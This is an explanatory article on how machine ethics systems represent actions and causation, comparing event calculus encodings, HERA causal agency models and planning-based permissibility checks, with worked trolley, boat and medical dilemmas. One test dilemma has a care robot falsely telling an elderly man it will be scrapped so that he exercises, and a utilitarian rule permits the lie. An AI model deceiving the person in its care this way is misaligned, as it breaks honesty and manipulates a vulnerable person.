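# How machine ethics systems represent actions: event calculus, causal agency models and POMDPs compared

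## What must a machine represent about an action before it can judge it?

Machine ethics is research on building systems that do some of the moral reasoning behind their own decisions, while most of AI ethics concerns how people should build and use machines. It combines computer science with moral philosophy, and its output ranges from theoretical essays to working robots. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 48 machine ethics systems in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) describes the aim as building AI agents that can reason about moral obligation and prohibition and act on the result.

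Some people doubt that machine ethics is a coherent idea. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), weak versions let a machine count as "having an ethics" without reflecting or even acting, though such a machine would not normally qualify, while strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. Either way, engineers face a more modest problem, because even a program that only screens a robot's plans needs some description of what the robot is about to do and what will result.

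Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, compares systems along seven axes, one of which is how a system represents and reasons about its own actions and those of others. The representation of ethical values is a separate axis, but Nallur adds that in existing systems it is not always clear whether the two are independent. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, argue that they should be, with a layer of ethical rules on top of a model of the world that contains no ethics. A programmer can then apply several moral principles to one description of a situation and reuse one principle across many situations. What the description has to contain still depends on the principles.

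### The trolley problem

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the chosen track will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the decision to a bystander, who can throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a companion case without a switch, the bystander can push an onlooker off a bridge over the track. The trolley will kill the onlooker and stop, saving the five. People tend to accept throwing the switch and reject pushing, although the number of deaths is the same. Nallur found the trolley problem to be the most popular dilemma for testing machine ethics systems.

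A *state* is how things stand at one moment, including where the trolley is, which way the switch points and who is alive. An *action* is something an agent does that can change the state. The bystander's action directly changes only the setting of the switch. The trolley then rolls on, takes whichever track the switch is set to and hits whoever is there. These are *automatic events*, which nobody chooses and which occur as soon as the conditions for them hold. A *consequence* of an action is a part of some later state that the action caused, and most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as causing it.

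An agent *omits* an action when it could have performed it but did not. A passer-by with no switch in reach has therefore not omitted to pull one. Foot similarly describes the relevant kind of allowing as not intervening, when one could, in a sequence of events already under way. So a machine needs a list of the actions open to an agent as well as a record of those the agent performed. Designers cannot avoid the issue by having the machine do nothing in controversial cases because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

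Philosophers dispute whether an omission can cause anything. If Anna does not water her plant and it dies, it seems natural to say that her failure killed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts this with David Armstrong's view that only things that are present can be causes. A programmer has to take a side, at least in practice, because a model either allows a bystander's inaction to have consequences or does not.

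In Foot's tram example, the driver will injure someone whichever way the tram goes, and so should do the least injury. A bystander who leaves the switch alone seems to be in a different position, having injured nobody and only failed to help. The tracks and the deaths are the same in both cases, so a machine applying Foot's distinction between injuring and not helping would need to represent each agent's relation to the moving tram as well as the number of deaths.

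A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, for example that the one person would have lived if the bystander had left the switch alone. Courts in the English-speaking world use a counterfactual as their main explicit test of factual causation. This *but-for test* asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it isolates whether the act made a difference to how the world went. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one person's death, and leaving it alone is a but-for cause of the deaths of the five. But the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when the failure is a but-for cause of it. There are exceptions, for instance for someone who created the danger.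 A machine that represented only but-for dependence would therefore miss the distinction courts draw between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

General causal claims also differ from claims about a single occasion. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern contrasts "smoking causes cancer", a claim of *type causation*, with the claim that Willard got cancer because he smoked for thirty years, a claim of *actual causation*. The general claim can be true while the particular one is false, since a smoker's cancer may have some other cause. A machine needs general knowledge of how trolleys and switches behave to predict the results of its options, and it needs to know the actual cause of a particular death to assign responsibility. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, want artificial agents to assign responsibility correctly for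 their own actions and those of others, so on their view the machine needs both kinds of knowledge.

### Which facts each moral principle needs

The *utilitarian principle* requires the least information. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a robot whose version of the principle permits an action if no available alternative has a higher total utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The machine must represent the available actions, their outcomes and the utilities, but not how a death came about or what the agent intended. Throwing the switch and pushing the onlooker therefore get the same verdict, because one death is better than five. Systems that learn from numerical rewards are naturally suited to this way of judging, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*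 (2025) observes, because their designers usually attach the rewards to outcomes.

The *Pareto principle* compares options consequence by consequence. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and the principle forbids only dominated options. Whether or not the bystander throws the switch, someone dies who would otherwise have lived, so neither option dominates and both are permitted. If the side track were empty, throwing the switch would dominate and leaving it alone would be forbidden. To work this out, the machine must represent the one person's death separately from the deaths of the five, because a total doesn't show who dies. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. That is some reason to think that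 listing consequences separately captures something people respond to.

The *principle of double effect* needs a good deal more. It is the doctrine that harm may be acceptable as an unintended side effect but not as a means. Berreby and colleagues state it as four conditions:

- The action itself is morally good or indifferent.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
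- The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

Throwing the switch passes because the five are safe once the trolley leaves their track, whether or not the person on the side track dies. In Foot's tram example, if the man on the narrow track managed to cling to the tunnel wall and survive, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. Pushing the onlooker fails because the plan uses the onlooker's death to save the five.

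Comparing outcomes cannot produce these two verdicts, because both cases start with six people alive and end with one dead and five alive. The cases differ in how the action leads to the outcome and in the agent's purpose, so the machine must represent both. Purpose also matters outside the double effect literature. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* presents a logic that evaluates actions done for certain purposes, whereas earlier systems mostly evaluated actions alone.

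Even when a model includes the route and the intention, its verdict can depend on how finely the modeller divides up events. Foot describes cave explorers who can escape a flood only by blowing up a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth, and who plead that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him to pieces. She thinks defenders of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this plea but would have trouble saying where to draw the line. A program that lists "explosion" and "death" as separate facts, with only the explosion needed for the escape, would classify the death as a side effect, as the explorers do.

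### Two shortcuts

Many systems don't represent how an action leads to its outcome. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) attribute most of the field's current limitations to this gap and describe two shortcuts that programmers take instead.

One way to represent the trolley problem is to write the deaths into the actions. The program defines "pull the lever" as an action that kills one person and "do nothing" as an action that kills five. The totals are correct, so this causes no problem for a utilitarian machine. But it gives pulling the lever the same form as shooting someone. Measured against a right to life, both of the bystander's options become bad in themselves. A machine that applied double effect in these terms would reject both at the first condition because of how the programmer wrote the problem down, before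 considering whether the deaths were means or side effects.

Berreby and colleagues found a related fault in Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier logic program for the trolley problem. Its rules labelled the death in the switch case as a non-intentional killing and the death in the pushing case as an intentional one, and another rule forbade intentional killing. The program's answers match common intuition, but the programmer had supplied the moral distinction that the program was meant to find. Each new variant of the problem also needs new labels.

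The other shortcut is to compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. The definition of pulling a lever then doesn't have to include killing, but the method goes wrong when anyone else acts too. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine that a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley diverts. Suppose the victim is the person on the side track, and the bystander throws the switch a moment later. The victim was alive in the first state and is dead in the last, and the comparison includes only the bystander's action, so the machine attributes the murder to the bystander.

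Under the but-for test, the bystander did not cause the death, since the victim would have been dead even if the switch had stayed where it was. But the hitman did not cause it either, since without the shot the trolley would have killed the same person shortly afterwards. This is overdetermination, in which more than one factor would have been enough to produce the outcome, and it is why Sarmiento and colleagues want a more elaborate account of causation than the but-for test.

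They think the shortcuts survived because the test problems were small. A thought experiment has few relevant factors, outcomes known for certain, and two or three possible actions. They expect wrong attributions of cause to become unavoidable once other agents can act at the same time. Their evidence is a handful of invented cases, which cannot show how often deployed systems would go wrong. But one such case is enough to show that a before-and-after comparison does not establish who caused what.

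Their remedy is to give the action only its immediate effect. Pulling the lever changes the trolley's path but doesn't directly kill or save anyone. The rest of the model describes how the trolley moves and what happens when it reaches people, and the machine has to work out the link between the lever and the death. The result still depends heavily on the modeller's choices. In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl accept that one event may cause another in one model but not in a closely related one, depending partly on which variables the modeller includes. They regard this as a strength, because people who disagree about causes can then argue about which model describes the situation better.

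Three formalisms represent actions differently. Berreby and colleagues use the event calculus, a logic that derives what is true at each moment from the events that have occurred, so a program can trace the events from the switch to the death. Lindner and colleagues, in the HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) project, use causal agency models, in which rules connect true-or-false facts and a program can set one fact directly to see which others change. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) uses partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, an agent chooses actions for their expected reward while part of the situation is hidden from it, and here the hidden part includes which outcomes are good.

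## How does the event calculus represent actions and their consequences?

The event calculus began as a tool for updating databases and understanding stories. Ordinary databases treat the order of updates as the order of events. *A logic-based calculus of events* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1986) represented the events themselves, so that a program could accept late information about the past and drop any default conclusion that the information contradicted.

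In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan describes a logic for inferring what is true at a given time from a record of what happens when and a description of what actions do. If eating makes Shanahan happy and he eats at 12:00, we can infer that he is happy at 12:05. His happiness is a *fluent*, a fact about the world that can change over time.

That conclusion assumes that nothing upset him in the meantime, and such assumptions are hard to express in logic. Suppose someone loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. The victim dies only if the gun is still loaded, but a description of what each action changes doesn't include the fact that sneezing leaves the gun loaded. Listing everything that each action leaves unchanged would be impractical. This difficulty is called the *frame problem*, and the event calculus handles it with a default called *inertia*, under which a fluent stays as it is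 unless an event changes it.

Berreby and colleagues adopted the event calculus in 2015 because it separates events, which occur, from fluents, which are conditions that hold or fail to hold. The main alternative was structural causal models, which connect variables by equations and are the basis of HERA's approach. Berreby and colleagues argue that these models cannot distinguish a condition from a change, or an action from an omission, and that judging responsibility requires both distinctions. Their extension of the calculus adds automatic events, simulations that test several options side by side and, from 2018, omissions.

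### What the modeller writes down

For each situation the modeller supplies a *planning context* made up of four kinds of fact:

- `initially(F)` means that fluent F is true at the start.
- `prec(F,E)` means that event E needs F to be true.
- `effect(E,F)` means that E makes F true, and `effect(E,neg(F))` means that E makes F false.
- `priority(E1,E2)` means that E1 blocks E2 when both are about to happen at the same moment.

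*Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) combines both versions of the trolley problem in one scenario. Each track is divided into numbered sections. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, and five people are on section 3. Two people, rather than the usual one, are on section 2 of the side track, which helps to distinguish the verdicts of different moral principles. Another person stands on a bridge over section 1 of the main track.

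The agent has two actions. Throwing the switch requires the train to be on section 0 of the main track and moves the train to section 0 of the side track. Pushing requires the person to be on the bridge and puts that person on the track below.

The model also has two automatic events. The train *runs* when it is on a section, which moves it to the next one. It *crashes* into a group when both are on the same section, which kills the group and takes the train off the track. Only the crash affects whether anyone is alive, so the model does not treat deaths as a direct effect of using the lever.

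Each event has fixed effects, so the modeller has to build conditional effects out of several events. The same article models a drug that cures some patients and kills others. The only effect of giving the drug is that the patients have received it. Separate automatic events then cure or kill each group, depending on which variant of the disease they have.

### How the program works out what happens

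The rest of the model is the *event motor*, a set of rules that stays the same for every situation. Berreby and colleagues write it in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of facts consistent with the rules. The rules below are slightly simplified and omit the label for the simulation. In them, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `not` means that the program cannot derive what follows. The first rule expresses inertia:

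`holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T), not nonInertial(F).`

A fluent that is true at one time point is still true at the next unless an event has ended ("clipped") it or it is *non-inertial*, meaning that it lasts for a single time point. Another rule makes a fluent true after any event that has it as an effect. In the 2015 version, the train's position was non-inertial because a moving train is on each section only briefly. The French article makes the position inertial and has each movement end it explicitly.

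The rules for events work in stages. An event is *complete* when all its preconditions hold. A complete automatic event is also *possible*, but an action must meet a further condition:

`possible(A,T) :- complete(A,T), performs(A,T), action(A).`

In words, an action is possible when its preconditions hold and an agent performs it. This is an odd use of "possible", since an action that the agent could take but doesn't choose is complete without being possible. An event is *overtaken* when another possible event has priority over it. The last stage is then simple:

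`occurs(E,T) :- possible(E,T), not overtaken(E,T).`

In words, every possible event occurs unless another event overtakes it.

The `performs` facts come from outside these rules. Berreby and colleagues describe `performs` as standing for the agent's "free will", so it depends on no preconditions. To test an option, the machine can add the fact that the agent throws the switch at time 0 and derive what follows. It also means that nothing earlier in the model can determine what an agent chooses. However, a scenario counts as valid only if every action that the agent performs in it actually occurs, which excludes throwing a switch that the train has already passed.

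Automatic events are more predictable than the *exogenous events* of the wider literature on reasoning about action. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) defines exogenous events as events that nature or other agents trigger and that the reasoning agent does not know about in advance. The program specifies what triggers each automatic event, so it can always predict that event.

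The modeller decides which events to treat as automatic, and this choice can hide an agent's decision. One treatment in the French article involves transplanting livers from patients whom the treatment has killed. Berreby and colleagues make each transplant an automatic event and acknowledge that this merges the doctor's later decisions into the first one. In the model, a doctor who chooses the treatment commits to the whole protocol and cannot stop before the transplants.

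Priorities determine what happens when two events are incompatible, for instance because each undoes what the other needs. In the event trace that Berreby and colleagues published in 2015, for example, the agent throws the switch at the same time point as the train runs forward. The train arrives on both the side track and the next section of the main track, and the program has to suppress its further movement along the main track. The French version gives every action priority over the train's movement, which removes the duplicate position. Because the priorities resolve such conflicts in advance, each choice of action leads to exactly one history.

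### Running the trolley

The program runs a separate simulation for each option. In both, the action comes first and the automatic events do the rest.

| Time | If the agent throws the switch | If the agent pushes the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the person off the bridge |
| 1 | The train runs from side section 0 to side section 1 | The train runs from main section 0 to main section 1 |
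| 2 | The train runs from side section 1 to side section 2 | The train crashes into the person on main section 1 |
| 3 | The train crashes into the two people on side section 2 | No further event |

The effects of an event hold from the next time point, so throwing the switch at time 0 puts the train on side section 0 at time 1. The preconditions for running along that section now hold, so the train runs, and it does the same on the next section. At time 3 the train shares a section with the two people, and both running and crashing are possible. Crashing has priority, so the train hits them and goes no further.

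In the other simulation, the push puts the person on main section 1 by time 1, the train arrives at time 2, and the crash again overtakes the train's run. If the agent took neither action, the train would start rolling at time 0 and hit the five at time 3. The push delays the train by one time point only because actions have priority over the train's movement. This delay is an artefact of the encoding and does not affect who dies.

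This record of which events occur and which fluents hold at each time point is the *event trace*. It shows the order of events but not which led to which. In the second simulation, for example, the push comes just before the train starts to move but does not cause the movement. The program needs a further set of rules to identify causes.

### Four causal relations

Berreby and colleagues define four relations between events, which differ in direction (whether the outcome came about or the agent avoided it) and strength (whether the chain ends in an automatic event or in someone's choice).

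| | Ends in an automatic event (strong) | Ends in someone's choice (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome produced | causes | enables |
| Outcome avoided | prevents | excludes |

There are two columns because an agent may be fully responsible for the automatic events it causes but, on this view, not for what other people choose to do. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm. If he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John has enabled Pat's action and Pat has caused the harm.

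A "choice" here can be an action or an omission. Someone who breaks the switch before the bystander reaches it excludes both throwing it and omitting to throw it, because the bystander can no longer do either. An action, an omission or an automatic event at the start of the chain can stand in any of the four relations to what follows.

The definition of *causing* links events through fluents. An event causes a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects and is true at the next time point. A fluent causes an automatic event if the fluent is one of the event's preconditions and is true when the event occurs. *Enabling* is defined the same way, except that the last step leads to an action or omission.

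In the first simulation, these definitions give a causal chain from the switch to the deaths. Throwing the switch puts the train on side section 0, which causes it to run to section 1. Being on section 1 causes it to run to section 2, and being on section 2 causes the crash. The program can therefore derive that throwing the switch caused the crash that killed two people, although nobody wrote that conclusion into it. The position of the two people also counts as a cause of the crash, because Berreby and colleagues do not try to separate true causes from background conditions, though that cause does not lead back to the agent.

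In the second simulation, the crash has two preconditions. The push put the person on the track and the train's own movement brought it there, so both are causes of the crash. The event trace left open whether the push also caused the train's movement, but no causal chain connects them.

Causing is also *transitive*. If the push causes a crash, the push also has whatever relation the crash has to a third event. Berreby and colleagues don't treat the other three relations as transitive, because it isn't obvious what to call, for example, enabling an action that then prevents something.

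### Why prevention needs an outcome that was about to happen

Preventing is harder to define than causing, since the event in question never occurs and so leaves nothing in the event trace. One event prevents an automatic event if it meets three conditions:

- It ends a fluent that the automatic event needed, either directly or by breaking a chain of automatic events that would have produced that fluent.
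- The automatic event's other preconditions hold.
- The automatic event does not occur.

Excluding has the same structure, with someone's choice in place of the automatic event.

Throwing the switch meets all three conditions for preventing the crash into the five: it ends the train's presence on main section 0, from which the train would have rolled on to section 3; the five are still on section 3; and no crash occurs there. In the push simulation, the crash into the one person stops the train and so prevents the crash into the five. The push also prevents the crash into the five, but only because it causes the crash into the one person. A program for the doctrine of double effect needs these two causal structures to tell the cases apart.

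Under the second condition, an agent gets no credit for averting events that were never going to happen. Throwing the switch also keeps the train from reaching main section 1, and the train's presence there is one of two preconditions for it to hit the person from the bridge. But that person is still on the bridge, so the other precondition is missing and the agent has not saved them. Similarly, Berreby and colleagues note that stopping a car with nobody in front of it prevents no collision.

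A program can test whether an action prevented an event by running the situation with and without the action and comparing the results. Berreby and colleagues avoided this in 2015 because it meant comparing separate answer sets after the solver had finished. They inferred prevention from the event's preconditions instead, which takes less computation but only approximates the comparison. In their first version, an action no longer counted as preventing an event if one of the event's preconditions was missing at any time. For example, if the five people on the track went home after the train had passed, the program would no longer conclude that the action had prevented their deaths.

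In the French article, Berreby and colleagues changed the rule so that the other preconditions must all hold at the same time at least once later on. This fixes the problem but makes the rule too loose in other cases. If the five left the track just before the train was due, the agent who threw the switch would still count as having saved them. Rerunning the scenario with the agent's choice reversed would reveal this mistake. The group also introduced that test in 2018.

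The new rule also has an odd result in the push simulation. When the train leaves main section 0, it ends its own presence there, and that presence could have led to the crash into the five. The train's ordinary forward movement therefore counts as preventing the crash. This does not affect the assessment of the push, because the push did not cause the movement, but it does mean that the program derives some preventions that nobody would recognise as preventions.

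A scenario's *causal trace* is the set of all relations that the program derives for it. The main entries for throwing the switch are that it causes the crash into the two people and prevents the crash into the five. The main entries for pushing are that it causes the crash into the one person and, through that crash, prevents the crash into the five.

### From causes to moral verdicts

Neither trace contains any ethics. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, add this in two further modules, which makes four in all:

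- The *action model* produces the event trace.
- The *causal model* turns the event trace into a causal trace.
- The *model of the Good* assesses how good or bad each event is.
- The *model of the Right* uses the causal trace, and where necessary the assessment of good and bad, to decide which actions are permissible.

Under a simple ban on killing, an action is impermissible if the causal trace contains a chain from that action to a killing, so the ban needs no model of the Good. A utilitarian rule also needs numbers, which the model of the Good provides. For each event, the model multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake, then subtracts the bad from the good. The model of the Right adds up these totals over all the consequences of an action and compares the available actions.

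In the worked example, a doctor must choose one of three experimental treatments for a hundred patients. One of these, Gamma, cures the most people, but 30 of its 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. The table shows the results of applying two principles under two accounts of what is good.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Act utilitarianism, valuing helpfulness | Act utilitarianism, valuing the right to life | Double effect, valuing helpfulness | Double effect, valuing the right to life |
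|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the doctor values helpfulness, cures count in favour of a treatment and deaths count against it. Gamma is then the best treatment, because it cures 20 more patients than it kills. If the doctor values the right to life instead, any effect on a patient that does not violate that right counts as good, even leaving the patient ill. Alpha is then the best, because it kills the fewest patients. The utilitarian rule and the causal trace are the same in both columns, so the verdict changes only because the account of the good changes. This is easy to see because the modules are separate.

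The doctrine of double effect forbids Gamma either way, because the causal trace shows that the deaths lead to the cures. The doctrine forbids Alpha only under helpfulness, where the harm outweighs the benefit.

Berreby and colleagues found that running the modules one after another was 8 to 14 times faster on their examples than running them as a single program. Because the modules are separate, a designer could also replace one with a different kind of program, such as a standard planner, if the replacement's output had the right format.

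### Limits

The framework represents intention only indirectly. For double effect, Berreby and colleagues assume that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. Their Kantian rule refers to the aim of an action, but the programmer supplies that aim as a fact. In the 2018 paper, they still list a proper treatment of intention as future work.

They also leave uncertainty for later. The model is deterministic, so each event has definite effects and each state leads to only one next state. The French version of the medical example shows one way around this. The doctor has no test for the six variants of the disease and knows only how common each one is, so the model divides the hundred patients into twenty groups of five and assigns each group a variant in the known proportions. This gives the expected totals but leaves out the chance that a real hundred patients would have a different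 mix.

Berreby and colleagues suggest that determinism could be relaxed by letting two incompatible events each have priority over the other. The solver would then return several answer sets, one for each order in which the events could happen. This would give the machine a list of possible histories, but not their probabilities.

The successor system from Sarmiento and colleagues still assumes discrete time and determinism, but it allows simultaneous events. It also replaces the earlier account of causation with a formal version of the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome.

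## How do causal agency models represent actions and their consequences?

A causal agency model in the HERA project is a set of facts, each true or false, with equations that determine some of them from others. It has no timeline, unlike the event calculus, which derives a history one time point at a time. To judge an option, the program marks one action as performed, solves the equations and checks whether the result satisfies a logical formula that expresses a moral principle. Lindner and colleagues wanted one model to serve several principles, partly so that a robot could hesitate, or ask a human, when the principles conflict.

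### The parts of a model

Formally, a causal agency model is a tuple `(A, C, F, I, u, W)`:

- `A` is the set of action variables, one of which stands for refraining in the examples below.
- `C` is the set of consequence variables.
- `F` is the set of structural equations, one for each consequence, which fix its value from the values of other variables.
- `I` lists, for each action, what the agent intends in performing it.
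- `u` gives each action and consequence a utility, which is a whole number.
- `W` is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true and all the others false.

The agent always intends the action itself. It cannot intend both a fact and its opposite, and it can intend only consequences that the action influences.

The trolley model has two equations, `one_dies := throw` and `five_die := ¬throw`. The symbol `:=` means that the right-hand side sets the value of the left-hand side, and `¬` means "not". Refraining has its own variable, but that variable appears in neither equation, so refraining never causes anything in the model.

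Lindner and colleagues model two more dilemmas in the same way. In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, that person dies and the three others survive. If they don't, all four drown. In the lying dilemma, a care robot is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well. He is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails, which gets him to do his daily exercises.

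| Dilemma | Structural equations (`∨` means "or") | Utilities | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | `one_dies := throw`; `five_die := ¬throw` | The one dies −1, lives +1; the five die −5, live +5 | The five live |
| Boat | `sinks := ¬throw`; `biggest_dies := throw ∨ sinks`; `three_die := sinks` | The biggest person dies −1, lives +1; the three die −3, live +3 | The three live |
| Lying | `false_belief := lie`; `motivated := false_belief`; `exercises := motivated`; `healthy := exercises` | False belief −1; healthy +5, unhealthy −5 | Mr Smith is healthy |

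The trolley model is much coarser than the event calculus version, in which the program traced the train from one section of track to the next until it hit someone. Here the modeller has worked out the result in advance and written it into the model. The model still represents the action and the death as separate variables, so throwing the switch can be morally neutral even though it leads to a death.

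The modeller decides whether to treat the action as neutral. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* applies a deontological rule that forbids only actions that are bad in themselves. In its trolley model, the rule permits pulling the lever, although many textbooks say that deontology forbids it. A modeller who regards pulling the lever as the same thing as killing can get the textbook answer by giving the pull a negative utility. The modeller has the same choice in the lying dilemma, where the utility of −1 can be assigned to the false belief or to the lie itself.

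### Solving the equations

One variable *depends* on another if changing the second can change the value that the first variable's equation gives it. HERA bans cycles of dependence, in which a variable affects itself through others. With such cycles, the equations might not determine the variables' values. For example, `x := y` and `y := x` have two solutions, while `x := ¬y` and `y := x` have none.

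The ban also rules out feedback. Mr Smith's better health might well make him keener to exercise, but an arrow from `healthy` back to `motivated` would close a loop. A modeller could represent this feedback only by using separate variables for his motivation at different times.

Without cycles, the program can work out the consequences level by level. Level one contains the consequences that depend only on actions, level two adds those that depend on actions and level-one consequences, and so on. Suppose the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. At level one, `sinks` is false. At level two, `biggest_dies` is true because `throw` is true, and `three_die` is false because `sinks` is false. If the crew refrain, `sinks`, `biggest_dies` and `three_die` are all true. Each option leads to exactly one outcome, so the model does not represent chance.

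### Interventions and but-for causes

To find causes, the program *intervenes* on the model, which means that it sets a variable by hand and overrides its equation. The equations for the other variables stay in place, and the program solves them again. (The 2017 definition could be read as leaving all the other variables unchanged, in which case no intervention would have any effect. Lindner and Möllney's later version replaces only the equation of the variable in question.)

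HERA's definition of a cause then has two conditions. Let `y` be a variable or its negation, and let `φ` be any formula. In option `w` of model `M`, `y` is an *actual but-for cause* of `φ` if and only if:

1. `M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ`
2. `M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ`

The symbol `⊨` means that the formula on its right is true in the model and option on its left, and `M{¬y}` is the model after an intervention that makes `y` false. The full condition is that `y` and `φ` both hold, and `φ` would not have held without `y`. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one person's death, because setting `throw` to false makes `one_dies` false. Throwing the biggest person into the sea is not a but-for cause of that person's death. The death is overdetermined, because without the throw the boat sinks and the person drowns.

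Lindner and colleagues call anything that an action causes in this sense a *direct consequence* of it, a term that can be misleading. Mr Smith's health is a direct consequence of the lie even though it comes at the end of a chain of four equations, but the biggest person's death is not a direct consequence of being thrown into the sea.

The but-for test simplifies Halpern and Pearl's definition of causality. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets out the full version, in which variables can have more than two values and *exogenous* variables represent background conditions that the model does not explain. HERA has no exogenous variables, and its equations start from the chosen option instead.

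HERA also drops two parts of the causal test. Halpern allows several facts to be a cause together, and a clause excludes any that are unnecessary. Without that clause, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. More importantly, he allows the test to hold other variables at their actual values. In his example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the test holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause.

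Lindner and colleagues say these refinements are not relevant to their purposes. Halpern proves that every but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions of the fuller definition. HERA's simplification therefore adds no causes, though it can miss some that would count under those versions in the same model.

### Utilitarian and Pareto verdicts

Neither the utilitarian principle nor the Pareto principle uses the causal test. For the utilitarian verdict, the program adds up the utilities of everything that holds under each option. For the Pareto verdict, it compares consequences one at a time, and option X dominates option Y if:

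- every good consequence of Y also holds under X;
- every bad consequence of X also holds under Y; and
- X has a good consequence that Y lacks, or avoids a bad one that Y has.

The table shows the totals and the verdicts. The absence of a false belief adds zero to the totals because Lindner and colleagues don't assign it a value.

| Dilemma | Total if the agent acts | Total if the agent refrains | Utilitarian principle permits | Pareto principle permits |
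|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | −1 + 5 = +4 | +1 − 5 = −4 | Throwing the switch | Both |
| Boat | −1 + 3 = +2 | −1 − 3 = −4 | Throwing the person | Throwing the person |
| Lying | −1 + 5 = +4 | 0 − 5 = −5 | Lying | Both |

The principles agree about the boat dilemma because refraining is better for nobody. The biggest person dies either way, and the other three die only if the crew refrain. In the trolley dilemma, each option is worse for someone, and the Pareto principle doesn't weigh one loss against the other. It uses only the signs of the utilities, so it would still permit refraining if five thousand people were on the main track. In the lying dilemma, refraining spares Mr Smith a false belief but leaves him unhealthy, so neither option dominates.

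The Pareto verdict on the boat depends on a single equation. If the modeller had copied the trolley model and written `biggest_dies := throw`, the biggest person would survive whenever the crew refrained, and refraining would be permissible. Lindner and colleagues warn that this model would be incorrect because the person dies in both cases, but the program could not have detected the mistake.

### What the format lacks

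Levels record which facts depend on which, but not when anything happens. A model cannot represent a bystander reaching the switch too late unless the modeller adds a variable for being late. It also cannot represent a sequence of actions, because each option contains only one action. A modeller could treat a whole sequence as one action, but the program could not then identify which step caused the harm.

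Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to build each model by hand. They took a step towards learning by giving the robot several models, each with a probability, and updating the probabilities as the robot sees people praise or punish outcomes. The models in their example differ only in their utilities. The robot can therefore learn that people value cake, but it could not revise the equation that links the switch to the death if it saw the switch fail. They left uncertainty about causes for future work.

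The 2017 models also contain no explicit agents or victims, so a principle cannot refer to who is harmed or whether the same person benefits. *Felix Lindner Publications* describes a 2018 version, by Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen, that adds the people an action affects and uses them to formalise Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means.

### From single choices to plans

A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, adapted HERA's principles to judge whole sequences. They argue that judging each action separately would not work, because a utilitarian program would then have to reject any step that temporarily lowered utility, even one needed to reach a much better final state.

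A standard planning formalism replaced the structural equations. Variables can have more than two values, and each action has preconditions and effects, where the effects may depend on the current state. Automatic events occur at times the modeller specifies, if their preconditions hold. The goal replaces the list of intentions.

In the planning version of the trolley problem, pulling the lever changes only the lever's position. At time point 1, an automatic event called `advance` moves the tram onto the track the lever selects. At time point 2, `advance` occurs again and kills whoever is on that track. The program can now derive the link between the lever and the death, much as it can in the event calculus. The utilities are unchanged, and the totals are still +4 for pulling and −4 for doing nothing.

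The totals cover only the final state of a plan. If a plan injures someone who recovers before the end, the injury does not count unless the modeller adds a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

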